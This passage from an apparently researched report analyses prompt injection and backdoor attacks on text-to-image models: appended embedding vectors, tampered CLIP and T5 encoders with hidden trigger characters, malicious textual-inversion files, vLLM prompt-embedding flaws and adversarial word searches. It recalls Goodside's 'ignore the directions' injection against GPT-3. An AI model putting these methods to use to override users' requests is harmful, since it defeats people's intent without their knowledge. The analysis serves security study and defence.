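Those 70 positions hold the end-of-text vectors, which had so much influence in the swapping experiment. A vector added before a CLIP encoder can change most of the conditioning sequence, so it doesn't have to outweigh the prompt by itself. But the typed word "car" reaches the same positions and usually leaves the cat in the picture, so the added vector must also push the end-of-text vectors strongly enough in the right direction.

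T5's attention works in both directions, so each position can take in information from the words before and after it. A vector added to T5's input can therefore change every output, including the one for "cat". In principle, it could weaken the information about the cat before it reaches the image model.

If the vector is added after the encoder, it makes no difference whether the encoder is CLIP or T5. Either way, the added vector competes with the prompt's unchanged vectors, including end-of-text vectors that still describe a cat.

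Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, attached learned vectors after the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They retrained the generator so that the names of certain objects, such as "cassette player", produced those objects only when the vectors were present. With the vectors attached, an image classifier's top prediction was the right object in 71.5% of pictures, close to the original model's 78.0%. The vectors entered only one of the generator's cross-attention layers. This shows that vectors attached after the encoder can determine whether an object appears. But the study used at least 77 vectors and trained the generator to respond to them, so it did not test the effect of one vector in an unmodified model.

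Bui and colleagues also warn that adding more vectors spreads the attention more thinly. Each added vector gets less, but the group can still get more in total. If ten added vectors score 5 and 76 others score 1, the ten get about 88% of the weight between them, compared with 42% if only one is added.

### Generators with several encoders

These mechanisms lead to different predictions for newer systems:

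| System | Vector added before an encoder | Vector added after the encoders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (one CLIP encoder) | Changes its own position and later ones | Leaves the prompt's vectors unchanged | Liu and colleagues found overrides, but the point of entry is unclear |
| DeepFloyd (T5) | Can change every position | Leaves the prompt's vectors unchanged | Liu and colleagues found overrides, but the point of entry is unclear |
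| Stable Diffusion XL (two CLIP encoders) | Changes only one encoder's part of each later row | One row covers both encoders | Prediction |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX (CLIP and T5) | Changes only that encoder's output | Leaves the prompt's vectors unchanged at first, but they can change during generation | Prediction |

Using several encoders should make it harder to override a prompt with a vector inserted before encoding. In Stable Diffusion XL, each row of 2,048 numbers joins the outputs of two CLIP encoders. A vector added to one encoder's input leaves the other encoder's part of the row describing a cat. Someone with white-box access could still search for one vector per encoder and adjust them together, so a second encoder makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues tested a related threat in Stable Diffusion 3, but they tampered with the encoders themselves.

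The number of encoders matters less after encoding, because the generator receives their combined output. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, joint attention lets the text vectors influence one another during generation, so an added vector could gain influence by gradually changing the vector for "cat". The user's words could also change the added vector, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

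When the text encoder is a language model, how much information the padding carries depends largely on how developers trained the encoder. *Padding Tone* examines LLaMA-UNet, whose developers trained Llama together with the image generator. Images made from the padding alone were much closer to the normal images (KID 0.48, where lower is closer) than images made from the words alone (KID 7.37). The padding nearest the prompt carried the most information. Images made from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP similarity to the prompt of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. A vector added after the words in such a system could probably spread its content through the padding, much as it could through the end-of-text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.x.

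FLUX.2 surrounds the prompt with a fixed template that receives most of the generator's attention. If its text encoder processes tokens from left to right, as most language models do, a vector added before encoding would change how any template tokens after the prompt are encoded. The generator's attention to those tokens would then increase the vector's influence on the image. A vector added after encoding would leave the template unchanged and have to compete with it for the generator's attention.

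## What makes an added input a prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" comes from attacks on language models. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of such attacks. Goodside had told OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text was a request to ignore the directions above and produce a joke phrase. GPT-3 produced the phrase, even when Goodside warned in the instruction that the text might contain tricks.

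Willison traced the problem to developers building software on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction and a stranger's text into one string, in which the model could not reliably tell the two apart. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and vulnerable software runs it. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their architecture at the time.

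Willison (2024) later complained that people were using his term "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its own safety rules. Under his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by its developer.

Official classifications define prompt injection more loosely. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). According to an OECD summary, it sorts them by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Its categories for generative AI include direct and indirect prompt injection, supply chain attacks and misuse. An attacker types a direct injection into the system, but leaves an indirect one somewhere the system will read it later, such as a web page.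 Willison objected to the 2024 edition because NIST treated jailbreaking as a form of direct injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP and MITRE, whose lists of threats many security teams use, also class jailbreaking as prompt injection.

The same appended embedding could fall under several of NIST's categories, depending on how someone uses it. If an attacker hides it in a file that other people download, that looks like a supply chain attack. If the attacker slips it into someone else's request, that resembles indirect injection. A user who adds it to get around a service's rules is presumably committing misuse.

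### A vector that contains no instruction

Goodside's sentence worked because GPT-3 could act on its meaning. An added vector contains no sentence, and the image generator treats everything it receives as a description of the picture, not as instructions to carry out. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptGuard* that text-to-image models have no direct equivalent of a system prompt, the separate text in which a developer sets rules for a language model. Text-to-image models treat all text as the user's, though FLUX.2's fixed template is a partial exception. This raises the question of what an added vector could be injected into.

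"Adversarial example" seems a better name at first, because it means an input optimised to make a model go wrong, and SAGE, the search program of Liu and colleagues, finds its vectors by this kind of optimisation. Willison himself mentions a related idea, universal adversarial triggers, which other researchers define as "input-agnostic sequences of tokens" that produce a specific prediction when joined to any input. Replacing the tokens with a vector gives almost the definition of a universal embedding.

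The term "adversarial example" describes how someone made an input, regardless of whom they used it against. Liu and colleagues added vectors to their own prompts, so they didn't hijack anyone's request. If they had added the same vectors to a stranger's request, the vectors would have been both adversarial examples and prompt injections.

Injection is possible in GPT-3 because the boundary between instructions and data is weak, so the word "injection" can still apply to most image generators, which have no such boundary. Willison's requirement that something join trusted and untrusted input also holds, because the vector goes into the same list as the prompt. The main difference is that the user of an image service needs protection from an outsider who overrides their prompt, whereas in Goodside's example the user was the attacker and the developer wrote the trusted text.

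### Whose aim, whose entry point and whose knowledge

Whether an added vector is an injection therefore depends on the people involved more than on the numbers in it. Three questions help to decide:

- Whose aim does the input serve?
- Who controls the place where it enters?
- Could the user know of it?

In a clear case of injection, the input serves an outsider's aim, enters at a place the outsider has no right to use, and leaves no trace that the user would notice before seeing the picture. In Goodside's translation example, these criteria apply to the developer rather than the user, because the developer wrote the prompt that the attack overrode.

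| Case | Whose aim? | Who controls the place of entry? | Could the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected embedding | An outsider's | The operator or the user, but not the outsider | Not from the written prompt |
| Jailbreak | The user's | The operator, who lets the user type there | Yes, the user wrote it |
| Backdoored model | That of whoever altered the model | No foreign input enters with the prompt | Not from the written prompt |
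| Ordinary textual inversion | The user's | The user | Yes, the user loads the file and types its placeholder |

A jailbreak and an injection can use the same technique, but a successful jailbreak gets around the operator's rule to give the user the requested picture, while an injection makes the user's own request fail.

In a backdoor attack, someone alters the model beforehand so that a trigger in an otherwise normal prompt produces a preset picture. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples. In one, the attackers add a trigger word to some captions in the training data and change the matching pictures. In another, the trigger is a letter from a different alphabet that looks like an ordinary one. Tampering with a text encoder, as Chen and colleagues did, is also a backdoor attack.

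The line between a prompt injection and a backdoor is less clear for an attack by Huang and colleagues that Wu and colleagues also discuss. The attack uses textual inversion to give a word pair such as "beautiful dog" its own embedding, so that the tokenizer treats the pair as a single new word. This adds a row to the vocabulary table but can leave the network's weights unchanged. Both names seem reasonable, because a foreign vector enters the prompt, as in an injection, but someone had to install it in the system first, as with a backdoor.

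Whether the user can see an added input does not alone determine whether it is a prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts a dispute over one of Goodside's attacks, which used invisible text. Pliny the Prompter, another well-known experimenter, questioned whether it was prompt injection. Someone who knowingly pastes invisible text into a prompt to get past a rule is jailbreaking, while someone who copies it from a web page without noticing is the victim of an injection. Goodside's original example was in plain view. What the user could know about an addition matters mainly because nobody can agree to one they have no way of discovering.

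### Safety vectors added to every prompt

Operators can append embeddings too. PromptGuard does this to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from making sexual, violent, political or disturbing pictures. Yuan and colleagues add an invented token to the vocabulary and train only its new row in the token embedding table. They learn a separate embedding for each of the four types of content and append all four to every prompt before the text encoder processes it.

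To train the vectors, they collected 789 prompts for unwanted pictures. An image-editing method produced an acceptable version of each picture by changing the objectionable part and keeping the rest of the scene. They also chose 200 harmless prompts about subjects such as animals, food and landscapes. With a harmless prompt, training keeps the generator's noise estimates accurate, as in textual inversion. With an unwanted one, it lowers this quantity, given here in simplified form:

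loss = (1 − λ) × (error on the acceptable picture) − λ × (error on the original picture)

The minus sign rewards bad estimates for the original picture, so training produces a vector that steers the generator away from that picture and towards the acceptable version. A higher λ puts more weight on avoiding the original.

Yuan and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts from separate collections. One automatic classifier judged 39.2% of the unprotected model's pictures unsafe and 5.8% of those made with PromptGuard. Another put the figures at 38.5% and 6.2%. Political content was the hardest to remove, with 12.2% of pictures still unsafe according to the first classifier. Average generation time rose only from 1.38 to 1.39 seconds per picture. Yuan and colleagues did no large human study, so these results leave out any unsafe pictures the classifiers missed.

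PromptGuard provides firmer evidence than Liu and colleagues' selected examples that the same vectors can work on many prompts. But its task was easier, because its vectors only have to remove certain content and keep the rest of the scene, while a universal embedding has to replace the whole request with a chosen object.

The method was also weaker on models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a single vector had cut the share of unsafe images from 71% to 3.5%. Yuan and colleagues trained a new vector against sexual content for Stable Diffusion XL, and the best setting lowered the share from 51% to 23.5%. For DeepFloyd, it fell from 45% to 21.5%. The second text encoder in Stable Diffusion XL might explain part of that model's gap, but DeepFloyd has only one encoder, so something else must matter too.

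#### The cost to harmless prompts

Yuan and colleagues measured PromptGuard's effect on harmless requests using captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The average CLIP similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.2652 to 0.2596. On their scale, which multiplies these scores by 100, that is a drop of 0.56, though they describe it as "within 0.5". Their table shows PromptGuard preserving this match better than four of the seven other protection methods they tested and worse than three, although they write that it did better than all seven. The average distance from the original photographs, on a scale meant to reflect human perception, rose slightly from 0.637 to 0.646.

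These changes are small on average, but a few pictures could still be badly altered. If one prompt in fifty lost its main object and the others stayed the same, the mean score would hardly move. Stronger settings can also do more damage. The vector against political content, used alone with λ at 0.7, lowered the score to 0.2229. Users would learn more from a count of how often a requested object disappeared, which Yuan and colleagues do not give.

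In PromptGuard, the operator adds the vectors to its own system, so this is not an injection by an outsider. When someone requests forbidden content, the vectors enforce the operator's rules against that person's wishes, which is the reverse of a jailbreak. Harmless requests are more awkward, because a user who doesn't object to the rules may still get a slightly different picture and cannot learn why unless the operator discloses the vectors.

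### Embeddings with censored words

A publisher can also build an override into an embedding that people download on purpose. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such an embedding for the Eiffel Tower. A prompt for a painting of the tower works normally, but a prompt for the tower on fire, an image that might support a false rumour, produces a red teapot.

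The training extends textual inversion with a second term:

loss = (error on the tower photographs, with ordinary prompts) + λ × (error on the teapot pictures, with prompts containing a censored word)

The first part trains the embedding to represent the tower, and the second links the censored phrase to the teapot. With ten censored words, calculating the full sum would make training take about 5.5 times as long, so Wu and colleagues instead randomly choose either an ordinary prompt or a censored one for each training example, with equal probability. They needed five photographs of the tower and two pictures of the teapot.

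Wu and colleagues later tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an older latent diffusion model, and 100 people judged whether the pictures matched the censored prompts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, 25% of pictures made with an ordinary tower embedding failed to match a prompt for a fire, compared with 98% for the censored embedding. Across four kinds of censored content, the censored embeddings blocked 95% to 100% of pictures in both models. These rates include some pictures that would have failed to match without censorship, because the measure counts any failure as protection. In one test, 47% of pictures from an ordinary embedding also failed to match.

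The censored phrase worked almost anywhere in the prompt, and the word "fire" alone was enough in 99.5% of cases. Ordinary use suffered little, as the pictures' average similarity to the original photographs stayed at 0.81 for the tower in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the largest drop in any test was from 0.85 to 0.80.

Longer lists caused more problems because one embedding can hold only a limited amount of information. When Wu and colleagues assigned different replacement pictures to different groups of words, some pictures merged, and an elephant statue came out in the shape of the red teapot. In the 2023 version, they also report that too much variety in the censored training prompts let arbitrary words trigger the replacement, so an innocent prompt could produce a teapot.

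In the 2023 version of the study, Wu and colleagues attributed some of the results to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in the 2025 version they gave many of the same figures for the older latent diffusion model. The later account is more likely to be right, because they describe the embedding as having 1,280 numbers, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768.

Wu and colleagues call their method a backdoor, although it doesn't alter the model. It resembles an injection in that the publisher's aim defeats the user's request. But the user chooses the file, loads it and types its placeholder, so whether it counts as an injection depends largely on what the publisher discloses. If the download page lists the censored words, the censorship is a condition of use that anyone can refuse by not downloading the file. If it doesn't, a user who downloads an embedding of the Eiffel Tower also receives an undisclosed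 override. The training method works the same way for a harmless word like "bicycle" as for "on fire", so users can't tell from the file whether the publisher meant well.

### Words that operators add

Operators have also changed prompts by adding ordinary words. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would show a more varied range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender, but it did not explain how. Users suspected that the service was adding words to their prompts, so they asked for pictures of a person holding a sign and left the sign's text open. Some of the signs showed words such as "black" or "female", which the users had not typed. This was good evidence that the service was adding words, though it could not show how often.

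In February 2024, Google's Gemini inaccurately showed people of varied ethnic backgrounds in historical scenes, including as founders of the United States. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He mentioned only tuning, so it is less certain than with DALL·E 2 that hidden words were the cause.

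Prompt rewriting has since become a documented feature. When OpenAI offered DALL·E 3 to developers in 2023, it told them that a language model would rewrite every prompt for safety and to add detail. The service returned the rewritten prompt with the image. Developers could not turn rewriting off, but OpenAI suggested wording that would minimize changes. Google also documented a prompt rewriter for its Imagen models and let developers disable it. People who use such models through a consumer app may not see the rewritten prompt or have the option to turn rewriting off.

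The argument against hidden additions is based on the user's intent. Someone who types "a firefighter" and gets a picture shaped by extra words will assume the model was responding only to "a firefighter". If the picture is wrong, rewording the prompt may not help, because the user does not know what else the model received. Researchers who study a model's biases through such a service would also unknowingly measure the effects of the operator's additions. For the user, this is much like an injection, because someone else has added words to the prompt without the user seeing them, and those words change the result.

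Operators can reply that a short prompt never determines a picture. "A firefighter" leaves open the person's age, sex, clothing and surroundings. Without added words, the model has to fill these in from patterns in its training data, which the user did not choose either. Rewriting prompts also improves pictures for people who do not know how to write detailed ones. And the operator is adding text to its own product, much as a camera maker decides how its cameras adjust colour.

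This defence is convincing when the added words fill a gap, but much weaker when they contradict something the user specified. A prompt for "a firefighter" leaves the person's sex open, so adding "female" contradicts nothing in the request. A prompt for the founders of the United States already determines roughly what the people should look like, even though it never mentions ethnicity. If added text changes that, it overrides the request, no matter who owns the system. It still isn't an injection in the security sense, because no outsider added the text. The operator can therefore address the problem by removing the added words or telling users about them, without having to defend the system against an attacker.

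It is easier to tell users what was added to their prompts when the addition is words rather than vectors. A service can return the rewritten prompt with the picture, so a user who asked for a red bicycle can read that the prompt now includes a beach at sunset. If an operator published all 3,072 numbers in PromptGuard's four vectors, users still would not know what had been added. To inform them, the operator would have to describe the vectors' purpose and show their effect, for instance by offering the same picture with and without them.

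## How a foreign embedding could enter a deployed system

An operator can append vectors to every prompt because it runs the software. To change someone else's picture, an outsider must first get a vector into a system that the operator or the user controls. They could publish an embedding file for people to download, send vectors through an interface that accepts them, or tamper with a text encoder before someone installs it. They could instead slip words into the prompt that have much the same effect, which also works on services that accept only typed text. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using any of these routes to override a stranger's prompt outside a laboratory.

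### Downloaded embedding files

Textual inversion files are an obvious vehicle, because people already download them from strangers. Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running image models, has a function that adds a file's placeholder to the tokenizer's vocabulary and its vector to the table of token embeddings. Desktop programs make this easier. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface for Stable Diffusion loads the files in a particular folder and uses each file's name as its placeholder. ComfyUI, another popular program, requires the user to write "embedding:" before the name. Civitai, a large model-sharing site, lets people download the files or use them in its online generator.

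In ordinary use, the vector has an effect only if the prompt contains its placeholder. If a file is advertised as a watercolour style but its placeholder produces a car every time, the user will probably suspect the file and delete it.

Negative prompts give a bad file more cover. A negative prompt lists what the picture should avoid, and many popular embedding files are meant for it. Users add them to almost every request to prevent blurred pictures or malformed hands. The negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt when the program combines its two noise estimates:

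estimate = negative + 7.5 × (prompt − negative)

The generator therefore moves away from whatever the file represents. A file that represented cats as well as blurred pictures could make cats harder to draw in all of a user's pictures, and the user might well blame the model. This follows from the formula, but measuring the strength of the effect would require an experiment.

LoRA files, which contain small changes to a network's weights, now far outnumber embedding files on the large sharing sites, although the exact proportion is uncertain. Most add-ons for newer models such as FLUX are LoRA files, so malicious embeddings would mainly threaten people who still use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or XL. A LoRA file would also suit an attacker better, because it can change how a model responds to ordinary words without needing a placeholder.

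#### Ordinary phrases as placeholders

An embedding becomes more dangerous if its placeholder is a phrase that people type anyway. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether customisation methods could make a phrase for one object produce pictures of another. They compared textual inversion with DreamBooth, which retrains the generator instead of adding a vector. For each test they made 100 pictures and used CLIP to decide which object each one showed.

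With textual inversion, phrases for a car or a fridge produced one of five other objects, such as a backpack or a clock, in at least 99% of pictures. With DreamBooth, the rate ranged from 44% to 100%. DreamBooth also damaged the rest of the model enough for a user to notice. When Huang and colleagues prompted the altered models for ordinary objects, the DreamBooth versions drew the right one in only 6% to 43% of pictures on average, depending on the object. The textual inversion versions did so in 99% or more, about as well as the original model, as you would expect if the method only adds a vector and leaves the generator unchanged.

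The swap worked reliably only when most of the training pictures showed the wrong object. It worked in 1% or 2% of cases when two of the six pictures were wrong, and in 98% or 99% when five were. One stray photograph in a user's collection is therefore unlikely to create an override by accident.

The measured tests all used a placeholder that combined an invented marker with a common noun. Huang and colleagues also tried "beautiful car", a phrase made only of common words. It produced pictures of a dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their normal meanings when used separately. This case is more worrying because someone could type the phrase innocently, but the only evidence for it is a set of sample pictures.

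Huang and colleagues assume that the victim downloads a complete model from an attacker who controlled its training. They collected no data on how people share or check such models. They also think the added entry would be hard to find among the tens of thousands in the vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic for a well-known model, because anyone who compared its vocabulary with the official one would see the extra entry, though few users would think to do this.

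This route requires white-box access during training to the model, or to another model that uses the same text encoder and generator. After that, the attacker only needs an account on a sharing site and people who will download the file. People who run open models themselves are exposed, as are customers of hosted generators that offer community add-ons. A service that doesn't let users choose models or add-ons is exposed only if its operator installs a malicious file. Some older embedding files carry a more serious risk than altered images, because their format allows them to run code on the user's computer when a program loads them.

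### Interfaces that accept vectors

Some software lets a caller send vectors directly, without a file or a placeholder. The best-documented example is vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. It can accept prompt embeddings, the vectors for a prompt, instead of text. This feature caused a series of security flaws in 2025 and 2026.

The flaws involved sparse tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a sparse tensor saves space by storing only the nonzero numbers, each with an index giving its position. To rebuild the full array, a program writes each number to its indexed position. vLLM uses the PyTorch library for this, and PyTorch did not check the indices by default, so an index outside the array could make vLLM write into memory it was using for something else.

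*CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, published in November 2025 by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that a caller could use to crash the server and possibly run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1, which the record describes as patched.

The patch only switched prompt embeddings off by default, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. If someone switched them back on, a malformed tensor could still crash their server. vLLM added the missing check in version 0.13.0.

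In June 2026, NVD published a separate record for the remaining flaw. The two later records differ on its severity. The January entry rates it 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker with an ordinary account could read data, change it and stop the service. NIST's June assessment is based on an attacker who needs no account but could only stop the service. The June record lists one Red Hat product as affected, the AI Inference Server, which is a commercial product built on vLLM.

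Even the new check could fail when requests arrived together. vLLM turned the check on before loading a tensor and then restored the previous setting, but all requests shared that setting. According to Rapid7, a security company, one request could therefore turn the check off before another request's bad tensor was loaded. This affected versions from a test release of 0.20.2 until 0.26.0, again only where the operator had enabled prompt embeddings.

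All of these were memory-safety flaws in a general serving engine. The danger came from malformed indices, regardless of what the vectors meant to a model. None of the records describes an image generator or a changed picture. For appended embeddings, they show only that widely used software has accepted vectors from remote callers, and that its developers at first checked those vectors too little. A vector that turns a cat into a car could have valid indices and get past all the fixes.

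#### Image software with the same kind of input

Diffusers is the clearest example for images. Many of its pipelines, including those for Stable Diffusion and FLUX, accept prompt embeddings instead of a written prompt. Embeddings supplied this way bypass the text encoder. Developers use the feature to emphasise particular words or to save memory by encoding prompts in advance.

Diffusers is a library, so a stranger can't send vectors to it unless a developer has built a service that passes them on. The large commercial image services generally accept words and pictures rather than vectors. The exposed services are therefore likely to be custom ones, such as a company's internal image server or a small host that gives customers access to every setting.

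Some systems also run the text encoder on a separate machine. FLUX.2's encoder is a large language model that doesn't fit on many home computers, and Hugging Face has published example code that sends the prompt to a remote encoder and receives the vectors back. The user has to trust whoever runs the encoder, because they could return the vectors for a car when the user asked for a cat. The prompt on the user's computer would be unchanged.

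An interface that accepts vectors normally gives callers control only over their own requests. A customer who adds a vector that produces a car has overridden their own prompt. To change someone else's picture, an outsider has to sit between the user and the generator, for instance by running a third-party app that forwards requests. Such an app could send a different written prompt instead, so it gains little from using a vector unless the operator or the user inspects the text. By contrast, the memory flaws in vLLM let one caller crash the server for everyone.

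### Tampered text encoders

An attacker can also change the network that produces the vectors instead of adding a vector to the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) first showed this for text-to-image systems in *Rickrolling the Artist*. In their opening example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley because one "o" in the prompt is a Cyrillic letter.

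Struppek and colleagues started with two copies of the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One copy stayed fixed, and they trained the other to reduce this sum:

loss = (difference from the fixed copy on normal prompts) + β × (difference from the target when the trigger is present)

The target is the fixed copy's output for the attacker's chosen prompt, such as a description of Rick Astley. The first part keeps normal prompts working, and the second makes any prompt with the trigger produce the target's vectors. The factor β sets the balance between them. The generator stays unchanged and draws what the vectors describe.

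Training one such trigger took about 100 seconds on a V100 graphics card. Struppek and colleagues put 32 triggers into a single encoder, each with its own target, and the encoder became only slightly worse at classifying ordinary pictures with CLIP. Emojis, names and common words also worked as triggers. Replacing one letter sometimes left traces of the original request, and they had to replace more letters to remove them.

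A tampered encoder can also affect other software. Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 triggers, without adapting it, into an image search engine, which then retrieved images close to the attacker's targets. They suggest that attackers could distribute such encoders through web addresses that imitate trusted ones, but they report no case of this.

#### Stable Diffusion 3 and its three encoders

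Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only one text encoder, so whoever controls it controls the whole conditioning sequence. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, which has three: a small CLIP encoder (CLIP-L), a larger one (CLIP-G) and T5-XXL, which has about 85% of the encoders' combined parameters. They trained each encoder separately with the same kind of loss and again used a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger. Then they tested every combination of tampered and original encoders to find the smallest set of tampered encoders needed for the attack to work.

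They also tested a cheaper method, MELT, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small LoRA add-ons for the encoders. The results below are for the smallest set of encoders that worked about as well as all three:

| Aim | Encoders needed | Success, retraining all their weights | Success with MELT | Share of all encoder parameters that MELT trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
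| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the share of parameters needed as "fewer than 0.2%", but replacing a whole prompt takes slightly more, 0.204%.

Extra encoders gave some protection to the prompt as a whole but none to a single object. Tampering with both CLIP encoders but not T5 replaced the whole prompt with the target in only 70% of cases, because T5 still supplied a correct description. But tampering with CLIP-G could turn a dog into a cat or a cup even though the other two encoders still described a dog. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 3 also sends a summary vector from each CLIP encoder to the generator by a separate path, which T5 does not use.

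If control of CLIP-G is enough to replace an object, a vector added before that encoder might be enough too, which weakens the case that several encoders would protect against an appended embedding. But a tampered encoder can change every vector it produces, whereas an added vector has to work through an encoder that still processes "dog" normally. The CLIP-G result also may not apply to other models. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier method, TWIST, that changed a dog into a cat in FLUX by tampering with T5 alone.

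The tests were fairly narrow. Chen and colleagues used 50 captions to measure success for whole prompts and styles, and in the object tests the trigger was always in the word "dog". Automatic classifiers determined whether each picture counted as a success. In the SAGE experiment, even a carefully chosen group of classifiers accepted some failures that human raters rejected, so the rates near 100% may be a little high. Tampering had little effect on picture quality for ordinary prompts. On a standard measure where lower is better, the model scored 24.46 before tampering and 25.01 with MELT's add-ons for replacing the whole prompt.

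#### Getting a tampered encoder installed

The small number of trained parameters matters mostly because it makes the add-on easier to distribute. At two bytes per parameter, the three full encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 take up about 11 gigabytes, while the MELT add-on that replaces an object would take up about 13 megabytes, a normal size for a LoRA file. An attacker might therefore be able to offer it as an ordinary add-on, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

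The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are public for CLIP and T5, but does not need the generator. Persuading someone to install the result is harder. People who assemble image software from parts they find online are the most exposed, along with small operators who do the same for customers. A company that trains its own encoder, or takes one from the original publisher and verifies the file, is at risk mainly from its own staff.

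The prompt must also contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because users often copy prompts from strangers and because tools that improve prompts could insert a rare character. The attacker would then have to succeed with both the encoder and the prompt. If the trigger is a common word, users will type it themselves, but the attack is also more likely to be discovered, because someone will soon notice if every prompt with the word "dog" produces a cup.

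A tampered encoder produces the usual number of vectors and adds no foreign one to the list. Training makes these vectors resemble what the original encoder would produce for the target prompt. They should therefore work as normal input to the generator and look, to anyone who inspects them, like a normal description of something the user didn't ask for.

### Typed words that work like a learned vector

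Outsiders can't directly insert an embedding into commercial services that accept only words, but adding some combinations of words to a prompt can still replace an object in the picture. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, adding four words that made no sense as a phrase replaced the object in more than 80% of pictures.

Finding the words required less access than SAGE does. Yang and colleagues used only the CLIP model, including its image encoder, and never ran the generator during the search. They looked for words that moved the whole prompt's CLIP vector towards both a picture of the target and a sentence describing it. The picture was more useful, and success fell quickly when they gave the sentence too much weight. Since many image systems have used a public CLIP encoder, an attacker could often run this search without access to the service.

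An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses has to hope that words found on one model work on another. Yang and colleagues' words worked less often when moved between two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, so the test is a poor guide to a service with a different kind of encoder. They also show examples from two commercial services, DALL-E 3 and Imagine Art, but don't give a success rate for either in their main results. A service that rewrites prompts with a language model might also remove or replace the odd words before they reach the generator.

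#### Much lower rates in a broader test

Object swaps were much harder in another experiment. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed by one noun, such as a swan or a horse swimming in a lake. For each pair, they searched ten times for a short addition to the first prompt that would produce the second picture. They made five pictures with each addition and counted it as successful if most matched the target. On a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 26.4% of the additions succeeded. With 1,000 pairs based on ordinary photo captions, the rate was 18.9%.

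Success often depended on the direction of the change. Changing a swan into a horse failed in all ten attempts, while changing a horse into a swan worked in nine. Changing a fish in an aquarium into a turtle also worked nine times out of ten, but changing the turtle into a fish never did. Shahgir and colleagues think the model is already biased towards certain objects in certain scenes. To measure this, they left the noun blank and compared the encoder's output for the incomplete prompt with its output for each of the two full prompts.

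This measure predicted success fairly well when combined with how reliably the model could draw the target on request. Attempts succeeded 60% of the time in the 27 pairs where both were favourable, and less than 5% of the time in the 19 pairs where both were unfavourable. The pattern was weaker in the larger set, where the rates were 34.9% and 8.7%. How natural the target sentence sounded, as judged by a language model, made almost no difference.

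The gap between 26.4% and Yang and colleagues' rate of more than 80% probably has several causes. Yang and colleagues used only five kinds of object and very plain prompts, whereas Shahgir and colleagues used many objects in particular settings. Their search methods also differed, and one rate is measured over pictures and the other over additions. Shahgir and colleagues' rate was lower even though they had the advantage of letting the search use the target's name, which it often did. Until someone runs both methods on the same prompts, the higher rate is best read as what a good search can do with common objects in simple scenes.

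#### The loss in moving from vectors to words

Liu and colleagues searched for both vectors and readable text with the same program, so their results give the nearest thing to a direct comparison. The table extends the earlier calculation for vectors, the chance that one search and one picture give a confirmed failure, to readable text:

| Model | With an added vector | With readable text |
|---|---|---|
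| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 76% | 40% |
| DeepFloyd | 69% | 31% |
| GLIDE | 83% | 54% |

Moving to readable text cut the chance by about a third for GLIDE and by about half for the other two. This calculation also removes much of the distortion from Liu and colleagues' looser standard of success for text.

The comparison still doesn't measure the loss for a chosen target, because a text counted as a success if the requested object disappeared, whatever the picture showed instead. Liu and colleagues also required sentences that people could understand, which is harder than finding any four words. Yang and colleagues report high rates, which suggests that much of the loss comes from requiring readable sentences and that an attacker who accepts nonsense would lose less.

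Nonsense words are easier to notice, however, because a user who looks at the final prompt will see that they don't belong. The attacker also has to get them into someone else's prompt, perhaps by publishing prompts for people to copy or by running a tool that improves prompts. Someone who controls the whole prompt doesn't need them, because they can replace "cat" with "car". The added words help only an attacker who can append text but can't remove any, or who wants the user's original request to remain visible.

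## Hidden inputs from images, caches and rendered text

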